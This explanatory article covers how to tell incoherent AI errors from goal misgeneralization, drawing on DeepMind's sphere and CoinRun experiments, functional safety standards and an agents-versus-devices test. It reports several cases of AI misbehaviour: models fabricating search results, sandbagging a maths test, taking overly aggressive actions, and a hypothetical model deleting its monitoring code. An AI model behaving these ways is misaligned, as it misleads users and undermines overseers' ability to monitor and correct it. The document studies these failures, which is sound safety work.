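# Telling incoherent model errors from competent pursuit of the wrong objective

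## Two ways a model can fail

When an AI model does something its developers did not intend, it may have malfunctioned, or it may have competently pursued an outcome that nobody chose. Telling these failures apart is an ongoing problem in AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. The two can look similar from the outside, and a fix for one may not help with the other. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced both failures in a single agent (a program that acts in an environment).

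### The agent and the spheres

DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, built a simulated world to test whether an agent could pick up a skill by watching somebody else. The world has bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. The agent earns points by entering the spheres in a certain repeating order, but the order changes from one episode to the next and nothing in the landscape reveals it. The agent gains a point for entering a sphere in the right order, loses a point for entering a wrong one, and gets nothing for going back into the sphere it has just left. Five spheres allow 24 different cycles, of which two earn points (an order and its reverse), so a blind guess succeeds one time in twelve.

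In training, an "expert" bot that had access to the correct order often visited the spheres alongside the agent. The agent could collect points without guessing by following the bot. The bot disappeared partway through some episodes, so remembering the route also helped the agent score. By the end of training, the agent typically visited the spheres in the correct order on its first try.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested a trained agent in situations it had not met before. In one test they flipped its view vertically, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing that made sense. In another they left its view alone but replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always heads for a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the anti-expert, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before, and visited one wrong sphere after another while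 its total reward became more and more negative. Its inputs always included its past rewards, so it had evidence that something was wrong. The researchers would have preferred it to follow for a sphere or two, treat the loss as a signal, and start exploring on its own.

In both tests, the intended objective, meaning what the developers or users want the model to achieve, was to visit the spheres in the right order. With its view flipped, the agent could no longer do the task competently, which is a capability failure. With the anti-expert, it remained competent but reliably stayed with its partner instead. An outcome of this kind is an unintended target. The word "target" describes what the behaviour achieves. It does not imply a wish or a representation of the goal stored in the network, and Shah and colleagues are explicit that their account needs neither. They call the anti-expert case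 goal misgeneralization, in which the abilities carry over to the new situation but the goal does not.

The scoring was correct. The agent earned reward only for its own visits to the right spheres, never for following its partner. Training did include a side exercise in predicting where the partner was, which presumably made the partner more salient. Nobody designed the environment to produce this failure. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a short account for lay readers, describes the failure as a by-product of the earlier work on imitation.

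### Why skill can make things worse

An agent in this world that does nothing, or moves at random, usually scores 0 or 1, because the first sphere it reaches always earns a point, whichever it is, and an agent moving at random among obstacles seldom gets much further. The agent that follows the anti-expert reaches many more spheres but loses a point for nearly every one, so the better it navigates, the faster it loses points. Shah and colleagues ran the agent with each kind of partner on 100 random seeds (starting values that fix the chance elements of a run), and with the anti-expert it scored far below a random policy.

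The same reasoning applies to other settings, up to a point. Most random sequences of actions accomplish very little, good or bad, because accomplishing anything takes many steps that fit together. A competent system takes those steps, and if they serve the wrong target, the damage can accumulate for as long as the system runs. But the comparison assumes that random actions do little harm, as is the case for an agent stuck at the edge of a toy landscape. They may do much more when an agent can delete a company's database with one command. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, expect that incoherent behaviour in capable systems will sometimes cause what they call industrial accidents. So incoherence can also be dangerous, mainly where a single wrong step can do serious damage.

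### What training leaves open

A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's score, which measures how closely its answers match the examples or, in reinforcement learning, how much reward its actions earn. Developers then usually freeze the weights and put the model to use. No one writes a goal into the model. The score depends only on what the model does in the situations that come up in training, so it provides no basis for choosing between two sets of weights that do equally well there.

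The agent could learn to follow its partner because, while the partner is an expert, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes" lead to the same places and earn the same points. The two goals produce different behavior only when the situation changes. Which one the model learns depends on the biases of the model and the training method, and partly on luck, such as the random initial weights.

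Researchers call such a change a distribution shift, meaning that the model is tested or used in a different range of situations from the one it was trained on. An anti-expert and an upside-down view are both distribution shifts for this agent. For a language model, the shift might be a kind of request that was rare in training, or a company's file system laid out unlike any in the training data. Some shift is almost unavoidable because no training set covers everything users will do.

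A perturbation is a change to a model's input, surroundings, sampling or weights that leaves the right action unchanged. Rewording a question without altering its meaning is one example. Flipping the agent's view is another, because the spheres stay in place and the same walk through the landscape still earns the same points. Swapping the partner does not quite qualify, because the agent should then stop following and explore. When a perturbation changes what a model does, something is wrong with how the model handles the task, but the change alone doesn't show what.

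### The same prompt, different answers

Language models complicate this because they can respond differently to the same input. A model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the answer should never vary.

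In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 runs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers varied because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum. That order depended on how many requests the server was processing together, which a user cannot see or control. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical.

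Both birthplaces are correct, so variation between runs is not in itself an error. Evaluators should pay attention to how small the cause was and how early it occurred. In an agent that works through dozens of steps, a rounding difference of this kind could decide which file it opens first, and every later step may follow sensibly from that file. The agent's behavior would then look deliberate even though it resulted from chance.

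It is just as easy to mistake a consistent capability failure for pursuit of the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues divide failures by whether repeated runs agree. In their account, a misaligned model produces consistent but undesired outcomes, while an incoherent one produces no consistent outcome. This is a sensible first division, but an agent with a flipped view may well drive itself into the same corner on every run, and it would be odd to conclude that it was pursuing the corner. The term "incoherent error", meaning a failure that no stable target explains, therefore covers some errors that repeat on every run as well as those that vary.

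### One action, several explanations

Diagnosis was easy for the DeepMind researchers because they knew what they had changed and could watch the agent's whole path. An evaluator more often starts from one bad action and has to work backwards to its cause.

Suppose a coding agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete. The deletion may have been noise that would not recur in the next fifty runs. The agent may have been unable to work out what depended on those files, or it may have misread its instructions or lost track of them over a long session. Or the deletion may have served some outcome that the agent's behaviour reliably works toward and its user never wanted. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) ran into this case in *Scheming in the wild*, when they collected reports of AI misbehaviour from the social network X to look for covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They call it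 perhaps the most fundamental problem in interpreting their data, and regard the line between "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" as inherently blurred. They had the language model that scored the reports assume a mundane error whenever the cause was unclear, which is a reasonable guard against false alarms but must also miss some real cases.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that "behavior underdetermines motivation", meaning that the same observed action could have many different causes. The post lists ten cases in which a model did something alarming and a closer look turned up a less alarming reason. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted false defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception on Anthropic's behalf, but the model had treated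 the planted text as an attempt to hijack it, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts. In another, DeepSeek R1 scored poorly on a mathematics test when the accompanying documents described the consequences of scoring too well. R1 had often taken the documents as an instruction to underperform.

The list was compiled to make a point, so it cannot show how often alarming behaviour has an innocent cause. A cause described as "benign" can also involve an unintended objective. When Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, took overly aggressive steps to finish its tasks, investigators attributed this to an overzealous drive to complete what the user had asked for, strong enough to outweigh the risks. That explanation clears the model of hostility but does little to rule out an unintended objective, since the user did not want the task finished by whatever means necessary. An evaluator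 who establishes that a model's motive was harmless can easily assume that its objective was too, though that is a separate finding.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which helps to tell the two failures apart, because a plan to get round a restriction reads differently from confusion about which folder is which. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer for a user, relies on this reasoning to separate goal-directed behaviour from general mistakes, but calls it an "imperfect proxy".

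### What depends on the answer

If a bad action came from an unlucky draw, running the model again may be enough, and Hägele and colleagues observe that resampling often fixes inconsistent failures. Resampling would most likely not have helped the agent that followed the anti-expert, because its tendency to follow was stable. It also doesn't help a model that fails the same way each time because the task is too hard for it.

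Telling the two failures apart matters more when the model's action affects the safeguards themselves. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and only trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the deletion was intentional subversion, the model will look for a way around the filter, and its developer needs stronger and much more expensive defences.

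General improvements in capability should reduce plain mistakes, but they may worsen failures in which a model pursues an unintended goal. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* excludes plain mistakes from its definition of unintended behaviour on the grounds that general improvements will probably resolve them. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, imagine a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and another that scores how good the result would be. Better predictions should mean fewer incompetent failures. But if the scoring part is systematically off, better predictions also let the system plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

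## Random and systematic faults in functional safety standards

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that protect people from machinery, such as a valve that shuts off the gas when the pressure climbs too high. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and ISO 26262 covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Both standards divide failures by cause into random hardware failures and systematic failures. These categories do not correspond, respectively, to incoherent error and competent pursuit of an unintended target in an AI model, because the same kind of cause can produce either behavior.

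### Faults, failures and their two kinds

A failure is an event, and a fault is a state. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a shutdown valve that has to close within 15 seconds. The valve fails when it exceeds that limit, and from then on it is in a fault state. ISO 26262 instead uses "fault" to mean an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, according to *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a help page from the software vendor Ansys. This sense suits software better, since a bug is in the code from the day a programmer writes it and the failure comes later, when the program meets a situation that triggers the bug.

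Under IEC 61508, a unit fails if it stops providing its function or operates "in any way other than as required", a clause that *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* quotes in full. A note in ISO 26262 distinguishes "as required" from "as specified", so a part that meets its specification exactly can still fail if the specification was wrong. A model that skilfully pursues an unintended target is therefore failing in the standards' sense, even when nothing in it has broken.

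In IEC 61508, a random hardware failure happens at a random time and results from physical degradation, such as corrosion or fatigue. A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a smoke detector installed in the wrong place, which may never detect smoke even though the device works perfectly. ISO 26262 defines systematic failures in much the same way.

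The line between random and systematic faults is partly a convention. ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on reliability calculations, also classifies some human slips as random, such as those due to tiredness or inattention (IADC Lexicon, *Random Failure*).

### Why only one kind gets a failure rate

Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but engineers can estimate the failure rate by observing a thousand of them. After early defects have shown up and before wear sets in, components fail at a roughly constant rate. If that rate is λ per hour, the chance that a component survives for t hours is e^(−λt). Engineers often state the rate in FIT, the number of failures in a billion hours. A component rated at 100 FIT has a little under a 1 percent chance of failing during ten years of continuous use.

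Engineers can combine the components' failure rates into a figure for the whole safety function and compare it with a target. IEC 61508 sets these targets as four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and SIL 4 allows less than one per 100 million hours.

This calculation leaves out systematic failures. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the safety consultancy exida, the committee members who drew up the categories excluded them because they reasoned that a change of design or procedure would fix such a failure permanently, so past failures would not help predict future ones. Lundteigen puts this in statistical terms, saying that if engineers remove the cause each time, the failures follow no distribution and there is no rate to estimate.

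The standards therefore address systematic failures by setting requirements for how people develop the system. For software, IEC 61508 lists techniques such as tracing each safety requirement into the architecture and back, checking the design mathematically, and using an independent monitor to watch the output. These techniques are meant to prevent or catch faults, but they do not measure how often the finished product will fail. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems (adopted unchanged by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024), engineers concentrated on random failures while safety functions were pure hardware and turned to systematic failures as software took over.

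### Why a bug can look random

IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic. Notes to its definitions limit random failures to hardware. The reasoning is that software does not wear out, every copy is identical, and a program that fails on a given input will fail on that input every time. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, uses the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Such a bug may appear only once a month and never during debugging, but its cause is a design error that every copy shares.

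The irregularity comes from the conditions that trigger the bug. Lundteigen and Rausand explain this with a diagram adapted from ISO/TR 12489, in which a systematic failure requires both an existing fault and a condition that triggers it. If the fault is present and the condition arises by chance with probability p, the failure also occurs with probability p.

Suppose a program mishandles one kind of request, which makes up one in 10,000 of the requests it receives. If the requests are independent, the failures follow a Bernoulli process, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure on each request. If the requests also arrive at random times, averaging two a minute, the program will fail about once every three and a half days, and the gaps between failures will follow the same exponential distribution as those of a component with a constant failure rate. Nobody could tell the bug from a hardware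 fault using only the dates in the failure log. But a programmer who replays the failing request will see it fail again on any machine. And if the program's new users send that kind of request ten times as often, its failure rate will rise tenfold with no change to the code.

### The dispute over software failure probabilities

Engineers disagree about whether such a rate is worth having, and Khlaaf argues that it is not. Hardware methods work because engineers know what each part should do and how often it breaks, whereas software failures tend to arise from the system's intended behaviour rather than from a broken part. In her view, measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems behind software failures. She considers these methods even less suitable for machine learning, because the models are larger, more complex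 and less predictable.

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* accepts that software failures are systematic but disputes the conclusion that statistics therefore has no role. The process that feeds inputs to a program may well be random, and if it is, the program's failures are random events that an engineer can study like any others.

exida goes further and wants every failure in the count. Systematic failures do stop safety devices from working, and the fixes for them do not always succeed. Some companies classify most of their failures as systematic, and if they then leave these out, their equipment looks safer than it is. Lundteigen reports that engineers commonly count both kinds, and suspects that systematic faults contribute the most. Manufacturers leave them out of their published rates, and maintenance crews often repair a device without removing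 the underlying cause. Both are writing about safety devices in general, so what they say about maintenance carries over to software only by analogy.

The case for probabilities seems right in principle, but very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and its failures arrive at a constant rate, an engineer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/t per hour. SIL 3 allows less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. To demonstrate that by testing alone, the program would have to run for 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is about 3,400 years, or nearly three and a half years with a thousand copies running at once. The test inputs would also have to resemble those of real use. After a bug is corrected, the test has to start again, because changed software counts as a new item.

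The failure rate is much easier to measure for an AI model that misbehaves in 2 percent of its runs. An evaluator can estimate it from a few hundred runs and use it to decide whether the model is fit for a task. The estimate doesn't show whether the model was confused or pursuing a goal when it misbehaved.

### Hazards in a system that works as built

ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that a vehicle's intended function is safe, so danger arises only when a fault makes the vehicle depart from that function. Automated driving made this assumption harder to defend. A car may brake hard in fast traffic because its camera has detected a life-sized photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van. The camera is working, the software has no bug in the ordinary sense, and the brakes do what the software commands.

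ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this sort. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which means a shortcoming in the specification of what the vehicle should do, or in the specification or performance of the parts that carry it out. Examples of the hazardous behaviour include a function that misperceives its surroundings, one that is not robust to variations in sensor input, and a decision-making algorithm that acts in ways people do not expect. The introduction singles out machine learning as an area where these causes are relevant. The hazard often stays hidden until some feature of the scene, which the standard calls a triggering condition, brings it out.

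ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it treats the two separately because they call for different measures. To address functional insufficiencies, developers may restrict where the function operates, change a sensor's requirements, or test the vehicle in a wide range of scenarios, partly to find hazardous ones they do not yet know about. They also monitor vehicles on the road.

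Goal misgeneralization fits this description well, though this is an inference from the definitions. When the DeepMind agent followed the anti-expert, its hardware was sound and its reward was correct. The network computed its outputs correctly from its weights, and the anti-expert was the triggering condition. The shortcoming was arguably in the specification. According to TR 5469, the training data and the loss function (the score that training is designed to minimise) take the place of a written specification in machine learning. The agent's training included no bad partners, so this specification didn't cover how to respond to one.

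The same agent's other failure is also a functional insufficiency. When its view was flipped, the agent could not make sense of its surroundings, which is close to the standard's first example. ISO 21448 therefore gives engineers a category for goal misgeneralization that the older standards lacked, but that category also includes an agent that has lost its skills.

### Documents written for AI

TR 5469 keeps IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure and its division between random hardware faults and systematic faults. It describes AI models as often deterministic, as IEC 61508 does other software, even though their output seems probabilistic. But it also allows statistical approaches, such as treating the AI system as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour and estimating a confidence interval on its maximum error for a given range of inputs. Again, the estimate holds only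 if the test data resemble the inputs the system receives in use.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle class I with the existing safety standards and class II with those standards plus additional methods. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. Deep learning models are more likely to belong in class II or III.

TR 5469 gives the example of a system that is rewarded for detecting people with a camera that sweeps an area. The system can score highest by locking on to people and following them, while missing critical events elsewhere. This is competent pursuit of an unintended target, caused by a badly chosen reward. TR 5469 discusses it under "reward hacking", among the problems of learning from an environment, and does not make it a separate kind of failure.

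ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers dangerous behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements. This list combines insufficiencies, the concern of ISO 21448, with the two traditional kinds of failure covered by ISO 26262. ISO lists both PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 as due for revision.

A more detailed successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still in preparation in 2026. The comment period on a committee draft of its third part, a collection of examples, closed on 11 April 2026. TS 22440 is important because a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I software directly but class II only in combination with TS 22440. That draft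 is on the website of BSI, the British standards body. The final text of the new edition's software part was ready for formal approval in June 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition, so engineers are still using the 2010 edition.

### Where a model's failures belong

The clearest random failure in an AI system is a flipped bit. A stray particle or a failing chip turns a 0 into a 1 in the memory that holds the weights, and the model computes with a wrong number from then on. The IEC 61508 wording fits this case awkwardly. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, objected that a photon that flips a bit causes a random event that hardly anyone would call degradation. The ISO 26262 wording, as given in eInfochips' *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262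 FAULTS and FAILURES*, avoids this problem because it requires only that the failure be unpredictable and follow a probability distribution. TR 5469 also discusses such flips, usually called soft errors, under random hardware failures.

Suppose someone asks a model running on working hardware to tidy a folder, and in 2 runs out of 100 it deletes the backups. Although the fault is intermittent, it is systematic by the standards' test, because fixing it requires a change of design. New hardware would not help, so the developers would have to change the weights, the instructions, the sampling settings or the model's permissions. The weights are the same in every run, and the random draw in sampling corresponds to the triggering condition in Lundteigen and Rausand's diagram. The rounding differences that the Thinking Machines researchers removed by rewriting the calculations were also systematic.

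This classification stretches the definition of a systematic failure a little. If the random draws come from a physical source, nothing "deterministic" connects the prompt to the deletion. But no hardware has degraded, so the deletion does not fit IEC 61508's only other category, random hardware failure. The classification is also a useful reminder that every copy of the model carries the same fault, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. Safety engineers call this problem common-cause failure.

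None of this depends on how competent the model is while it fails. The following table shows that cause and competence vary separately. The examples in the first row are hypothetical, and the second row contains the two failures of the DeepMind agent.

| | Incompetent behaviour | Capable behaviour toward a wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Random cause** | A flipped bit corrupts a weight, and a language model produces gibberish. | A flipped bit changes the address stored in a delivery robot, and the robot drives skilfully to the wrong house. |
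| **Systematic cause** | The agent's view is upside down, and it gets stuck near the top of the map. | The agent's partner is an anti-expert, and it follows the partner to one wrong sphere after another. |

The delivery robot is the case most likely to mislead. Its route planning and steering still work, so it will find its way around roadworks and keep returning to the same wrong house until somebody corrects the address. An observer who correctly saw that the robot reliably brings about an outcome nobody intended could wrongly conclude that its design or training was the cause. The agent with the flipped view can mislead in the opposite way, because its failure may recur every time without serving any outcome.

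An evaluator can use the engineering distinction to decide where to look for a remedy. A random fault calls for better hardware or checks that catch corrupted data, while a systematic fault calls for a change to the model or the way people use it. The evaluator can't tell from either finding whether the model has a goal. To learn that, they must look at what the model does when its situation changes.

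## Goal misgeneralization experiments and the test for goal-directedness

One way to find out what an agent is pursuing is to train it where two goals call for the same behaviour, then test it where they call for different ones. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this with simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also proposed a calculation for telling a broken agent from a misdirected one. Their agents were small networks that saw only the screen, so the failure rates are weak evidence about today's language models, but researchers who study the same failure in language models still start from this work.

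### Games in which two goals come apart

Most of the games came from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which software generates each new level, so an agent cannot do well by memorising a few levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, as competently as before.

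The agent had trained on 100,000 levels that varied in almost everything except the coin's position. That variety made its skills robust but did not teach it to pursue the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and raising that percentage helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level collected coins anywhere in the level.

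An agent that ignores coins still bumps into some by chance, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agent missed the real coin less often than that, so the coin may have attracted it a little. Shah and colleagues found no such effect in their version, where the agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

Two further experiments used mazes. In one, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because by then the corner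 was often the wrong place to go.

In the other maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between colour and shape. It chose the yellow gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the only path to the gem led through the red line). Whether this is an error depends on what the developers wanted, since training did not establish whether colour or shape mattered.

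Keys and Chests is a maze game in which each chest takes one key and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys because it came across them more often than it earned reward, and because they predicted reward well in training. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in a corner of the screen. In those episodes it was pursuing an unintended target and also mistaking the pictures for keys it could collect.

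### Which wrong goal?

The CoinRun agent runs to the end of the level, which fits more than one goal. It might have learned to move right, or to move to the wall that used to be next to the coin. Both goals lead to the same place in ordinary levels, so the researchers built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits the goal of moving right and counts against the goal of moving to the wall.

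The training method trains an actor, which chooses the moves, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall and fell as it went on to the right. The critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, but the actor it helped to train had learned to go right, so an evaluator who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have been wrong.

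### Counting the two failures separately

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when it reached the end without getting the coin.

The researchers measured capability failures in the training environments, where the coin was usually at the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization in the test environments, where it could be anywhere. The two rates therefore cannot be added together or treated as shares of one total. The capability failure rate shows that the agent could get through ordinary levels. The test levels differed only in the coin's position, so this skill very probably carried over to them.

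The counting rule works because the researchers already suspected which wrong outcome to look for. If an agent had competently sought out an unremarkable spot in the middle of the level, it would have counted as stuck. A more general test has to detect goal-seeking even when the goal isn't known in advance.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed a test for goal-directedness. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some things by their mechanism and others by their goals, depending on which helps them predict. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't improve predictions, since it leaves the stone's curved path unexplained. A goal is more useful for explaining a network that plays Go well, because "it wants to win" is short and informative, while the network's mechanism is a huge list of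 weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its mechanism ("heat when it is cold") and its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally simple to describe.

To calculate this, an observer lists the goals a system might have and works out, for each goal R, how probable the observed path τ would be if an agent were pursuing R. Langosco and colleagues allowed for an imperfect agent, which makes one of the best available moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and they averaged over every value of ε from 0 to 1.

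Next, the observer lists the possible "devices", meaning systems that react to what is in front of them without regard to where it leads. In a gridworld (a simple world of square cells), a device is a table of reactions such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". Devices may also make random errors. Weighting every goal and every device by its prior probability gives two mixtures:

P(τ | agent) = Σ_R P(R) · P(τ | R)

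P(τ | device) = Σ_d P(d) · P(τ | d)

If the observer considers agents and devices equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | τ) = P(τ | agent) / [P(τ | agent) + P(τ | device)]

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when a policy gets low reward in the new environment and P(τ | agent) > P(τ | device) on average over the paths τ it takes there. The same calculation indicates which goal R the agent has, since P(R | τ) is proportional to P(R) · P(τ | R).

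A small example shows why purposeful paths stand out. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to some square, and every step is the only best move towards it. Averaged over ε, an agent with that goal would produce this path with probability 1/21. If 400 squares are equally likely as goals, this goal alone contributes 1/8,400 to the path's probability under the agent mixture. Choosing among four directions at random would produce the same path with a probability of about one in a trillion. A device does better than random choice because it can follow a corridor, but it can't use a destination to choose its moves.

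The researchers applied the test to four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 gridworld, counting every accessible square as a possible goal. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | −log P(τ \| agent) | −log P(τ \| device) | P(agent \| τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
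| Start moved, policy wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Policy finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the policy that went to the old place, the agent mixture made the path about eight million times as probable as the device mixture did. The two mixtures gave much closer probabilities for the wandering policy's path. Fifty random choices among four directions have a negative log-probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69, so neither mixture made that path much more probable than chance would.

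### How far the test can be trusted

The researchers scripted these paths to imitate what a trained policy might do, rather than recording them from a trained network. For the capability failure, they had the policy move at random for 50 steps unless it crossed the route it had memorised, which it then followed to the goal. The result therefore shows that the calculation can distinguish goal-seeking from near-random wandering, which is the easiest version of the problem.

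Orseau and colleagues had tried harder cases in a similar world, where the possible goals were four coloured balloons. The test classified a system that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device with near certainty, and did the same for one that turned whenever it met a wall. Both behaviours repeat perfectly, so repetition alone does not lead the test to classify a system as an agent. Clumsy movement does not rule out that classification either, since the test still classified a system as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

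However, the verdict depends on which possible explanations the observer lists. One path headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The observer classified the path as an agent's when the list included agents that could change their goal partway, but a device explained it better when every agent on the list had a fixed goal.

A longer list of possible goals can also produce false positives. Suppose an agent with an upside-down view, like the one in the sphere-following experiment, ends up in the same corner from every starting point. If the list includes every square and the agent's route is direct enough, the test could well identify the corner as the agent's goal.

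Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over objectives is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. They also find the split into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a group of agents does not fit naturally into either category.

### Could the model have done what was wanted?

Shah and colleagues add a condition that helps with the corner, which is that the model must have been capable of achieving the intended objective in the new situation. They count a model as capable of a task if people can tune it to do the task well, by prompting it differently or training it a little more, in much less time than training a model from scratch would take. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view the untuned model as performing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization then means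 that the model is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and inconsistent with the intended one.

The two definitions disagree about an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal but lacks the ability to achieve the right one. In a CoinRun level, for example, the coin might lie on a ledge that the agent can reach only with a kind of jump it never learned. The agent runs to the end of the level and earns nothing. This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but a capability failure under Shah and colleagues'. Shah and colleagues' classification seems better for diagnosis, because a developer who corrected only the agent's goal would still have an agent that could not reach the coin.

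Shah and colleagues illustrate the condition with a toy example of a flight-booking assistant. It scores flights by a weighted sum of their cost, their number of stops and whether they fly at night, and learns the weights from Alice's two past bookings. Both times, she took the only non-stop flight. Weights of −1, −5 and −3 explain her choices and match what she wants, which is a cheap direct flight by day. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 favour expensive night flights but explain her choices equally well, because a strong dislike of stops accounts for both bookings by itself. An assistant that learns the second set books the flight Alice would like least. Tuning it to book the right flight means changing three numbers, so it was clearly capable of booking that flight.

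Capability is harder to judge in a neural network, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of it provisional. One of their examples is Monster Gridworld, where an agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but when a monster hits an agent with a shield, the collision destroys both monster and shield. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards. The researchers trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps stopped seeking shields once the monsters were gone and picked up no more of them than a random agent would.

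The first agent still collected some apples, so it probably could have done what was wanted. The success of the agents trained for longer is weaker evidence than it seems, because it does not show how quickly the first agent could have been retuned. The first agent's goal is also unclear. It took fewer shields than an agent that always prioritized them, but more than one that collected them only for protection from monsters, and Shah and colleagues place its goal somewhere in between. A goal that an observer can adjust to fit the behavior explains less than one fixed in advance.

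Their language model example raises a different doubt. They told Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to give the value of an expression such as j + o − 6 once it knew all the variables. They also gave it ten sample dialogues, in which each expression had exactly two unknowns and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher coped with new expressions that had one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and after the user typed 6, it gave the correct answer, 8.

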